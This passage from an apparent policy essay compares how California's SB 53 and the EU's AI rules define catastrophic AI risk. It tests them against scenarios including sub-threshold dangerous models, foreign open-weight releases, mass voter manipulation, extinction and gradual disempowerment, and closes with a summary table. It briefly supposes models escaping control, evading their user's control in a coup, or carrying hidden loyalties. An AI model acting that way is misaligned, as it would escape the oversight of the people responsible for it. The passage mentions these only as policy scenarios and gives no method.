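### Small models and distant developers

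Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and the model gives a novice expert-level help with a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. The case would fit SB 53's definition if the model were a "frontier model", but that term covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As dangerous abilities require less computation, more models below that threshold could have them.

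The European Commission can designate a smaller model only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. By the time a small model gains a dangerous ability, the most advanced models have usually improved further, so the small model does not meet that test. Hacker and colleagues object that older and simpler models can still do serious harm, and cite image models that people have used to make fake nude pictures.

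Legislators could require models of any size to be tested for dangerous abilities. Somebody would have to pay for the testing, and there are far more small models than frontier ones. Testing only models designed for a risky field such as virology would be cheaper, but it would miss general models that happened to be good at that field.

Now suppose a foreign company with no staff, property or customers in California trains a model above the threshold and publishes the weights online. The model meets SB 53's definition, and the company is a "person" who trained it. The attorney general could sue but might have no way to collect a fine. The EU's rules also cover foreign providers that place models on the European market, but no order can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

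Changing the definition wouldn't help with the foreign company. Governments would need agreements with the company's home country, or protections that work no matter who made the model. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, for example, could refuse to supply the genes of a dangerous virus.

### Mass manipulation

The Code of Practice's account of harmful manipulation emphasises long conversations, personalised messages and people who don't realise that someone is influencing them.

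Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to talk privately with 4 million voters, posing as a different sympathetic neighbour each time. It changes the votes of 2% of them, or 80,000 people, in an election decided by 50,000 votes. Signatories of the Code must assess this danger. A company that hasn't signed could argue that the danger isn't specific to frontier models, although the EU definition's references to fundamental rights and society would favour the AI Office.

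SB 53 doesn't cover the campaign, because nobody died, no property was lost and lying to voters isn't a listed crime. Even if the result set off riots that killed 60 people, the model wouldn't have caused the deaths in a way the law covers, because people in the riots would have done the killing and the model neither escaped control nor helped with a weapon of mass destruction.

California could add manipulation to the list, but it would also need a different harm threshold, since deaths and property losses are poor measures of the harm from a stolen election. The number of people targeted might work better. A ban on persuasive speech would face a First Amendment challenge, so a duty to test models and publish the results would be legally safer.

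Other laws may also be better suited to the problem. Hacker and colleagues point out that platform assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act cover elections and public debate. A platform can see thousands of accounts sending similar messages, but the model's developer may not be able to if the group runs the model on its own computers.

### Human extinction

Read literally, every definition covers human extinction if it comes about in a way the law recognises. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which would include an escaped model killing everyone. But the developer would have the same duty to describe that risk in a public plan, and face the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, as it would for a risk of 51 serious injuries.

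These thresholds suit disasters that leave the state intact. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that SB 53's threshold is consistent with the most severe level in China's natural disaster relief plan. After an earthquake of that size, rescuers can still arrive, officials can investigate and courts can decide who should pay. Human extinction would leave no attorney general to bring a case and no victims to compensate, so the law can help only through what it requires companies to do beforehand.

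Financial deterrence fails once a disaster would bankrupt the developer, and insurance can't fully make up for that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. It considers larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, nearly uninsurable.

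SB 53 requires little of a company before such a disaster beyond following its own plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law doesn't require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has found. One of the law's nonbinding findings refers to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which would mean much more effort to prevent extinction than to prevent a smaller disaster.

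A company could also dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as too unlikely to be "material", even though that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That argument is harder to make in the EU, where the definition of risk includes severity.

Legislators could create a higher category for irreparable harms, with a lower probability threshold and compulsory precautions. For the category to be of much use, an official would need the power to stop a model before it causes harm, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. That would require California to move from a disclosure law to something closer to a licensing system.

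### The case for narrow definitions

SB 53's harm threshold is a minimum, so the law covers a pandemic as well as a poisoning that injures 51 people. Most of the scenarios above fall outside the law for reasons other than the scale of harm. Manipulation and gradual disempowerment would remain outside it no matter how many people they harmed.

A better argument is that nobody can enforce a duty to prevent a vaguely defined harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that considers a risk only if it can identify a causal pathway to the disaster and simulate a threat along it, and only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company can test whether its model helps a novice grow a virus, but if the state told it to assess "loss of human influence", it wouldn't know what to test, and the attorney general would struggle to prove that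 its assessment was poor.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, including AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. But a government statistics office could collect those figures more easily than a developer could. The argument from vagueness is therefore persuasive against making developers responsible for gradual disempowerment, but weak against counting the 10,000 thefts, because a company can test for a small theft as easily as for a large one.

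Other laws cover some of these cases. Theft and armed rebellion are crimes, and electricity regulators have rules to prevent blackouts. But criminal law mostly applies after the harm, and to someone who intended it. It does little about an accident involving several companies' models, or about a criminal who has taken over the government.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislators also foresaw further legislation on models from smaller companies or behind the frontier, but they didn't mention any of the other gaps. An omission matters less in a California law, which the state can amend within a year, than in a federal law, which ARI warns can take years to update even when most people agree on the change. In Europe, the chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter proposed reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

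The width of a definition should depend on the duties attached to it. For incident reporting, Arnold and Llerena propose wider categories for light duties and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. The same approach makes sense for risk assessments. A frontier developer could write two pages on how its model might interact with competitors' models with very little effort, but a power to ban the model needs a definition that a court can apply. SB 53 imposes mostly light duties, so its definition could be much wider.

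Requiring safety staff to write about more dangers would still leave them less time for the worst ones. The best candidates for inclusion are dangers that a developer can both test for and reduce, which favours related thefts, hidden loyalties, manipulation and automated research. Gradual disempowerment and the foreign developer scenario mainly need government action.

| Scenario | SB 53 | EU definition | What would close the gap |
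|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | Excluded by "single incident" and the list of routes | Arguable; "society as a whole" fits, but "specific to the high-impact capabilities" may not | Another kind of law, such as taxes, human-oversight rules and international agreements |
| 10,000 thefts of $1 million | Probably excluded by "single incident" | Arguable; depends on whether older models could do the same | Wording that counts related incidents together |
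| Seizure of power by a small group | Excluded if bloodless; a violent coup may count if the model evades its user's control | Covered in principle, but not for exclusively military systems | Wording on hidden loyalties, plus rules on how governments buy and command AI |
| Interaction of several developers' models | Usually excluded by the list of routes | Arguable; the Code lists interaction as a source of risk | Wording on combined harm, plus joint tests run by a public body |
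| Automated AI research before release | Counts only if it could foreseeably lead to harm by a listed route | Named in the Code, but the Act's coverage of internal use is disputed | Wording on internal use, plus inspectors |
| Dangerous model below the compute line | Excluded by "frontier model" | Covered only if equivalent to the most advanced models | Wording that adds a test of dangerous abilities |
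| Open model from a developer out of reach | Can count, but the state may be unable to enforce its duties | Can count, but nobody can recall the weights | International agreements and protections such as DNA screening |
| Mass manipulation | Excluded by the harm threshold and the list of routes | Covered; compulsory for signatories of the Code | Wording that adds a route and a suitable threshold, plus rules for platforms |
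| Human extinction | Counts if sudden and by a listed route, with the same duties as for 51 serious injuries | Covered, with more weight on severity | A higher category of harm, plus power to stop a model in advance |
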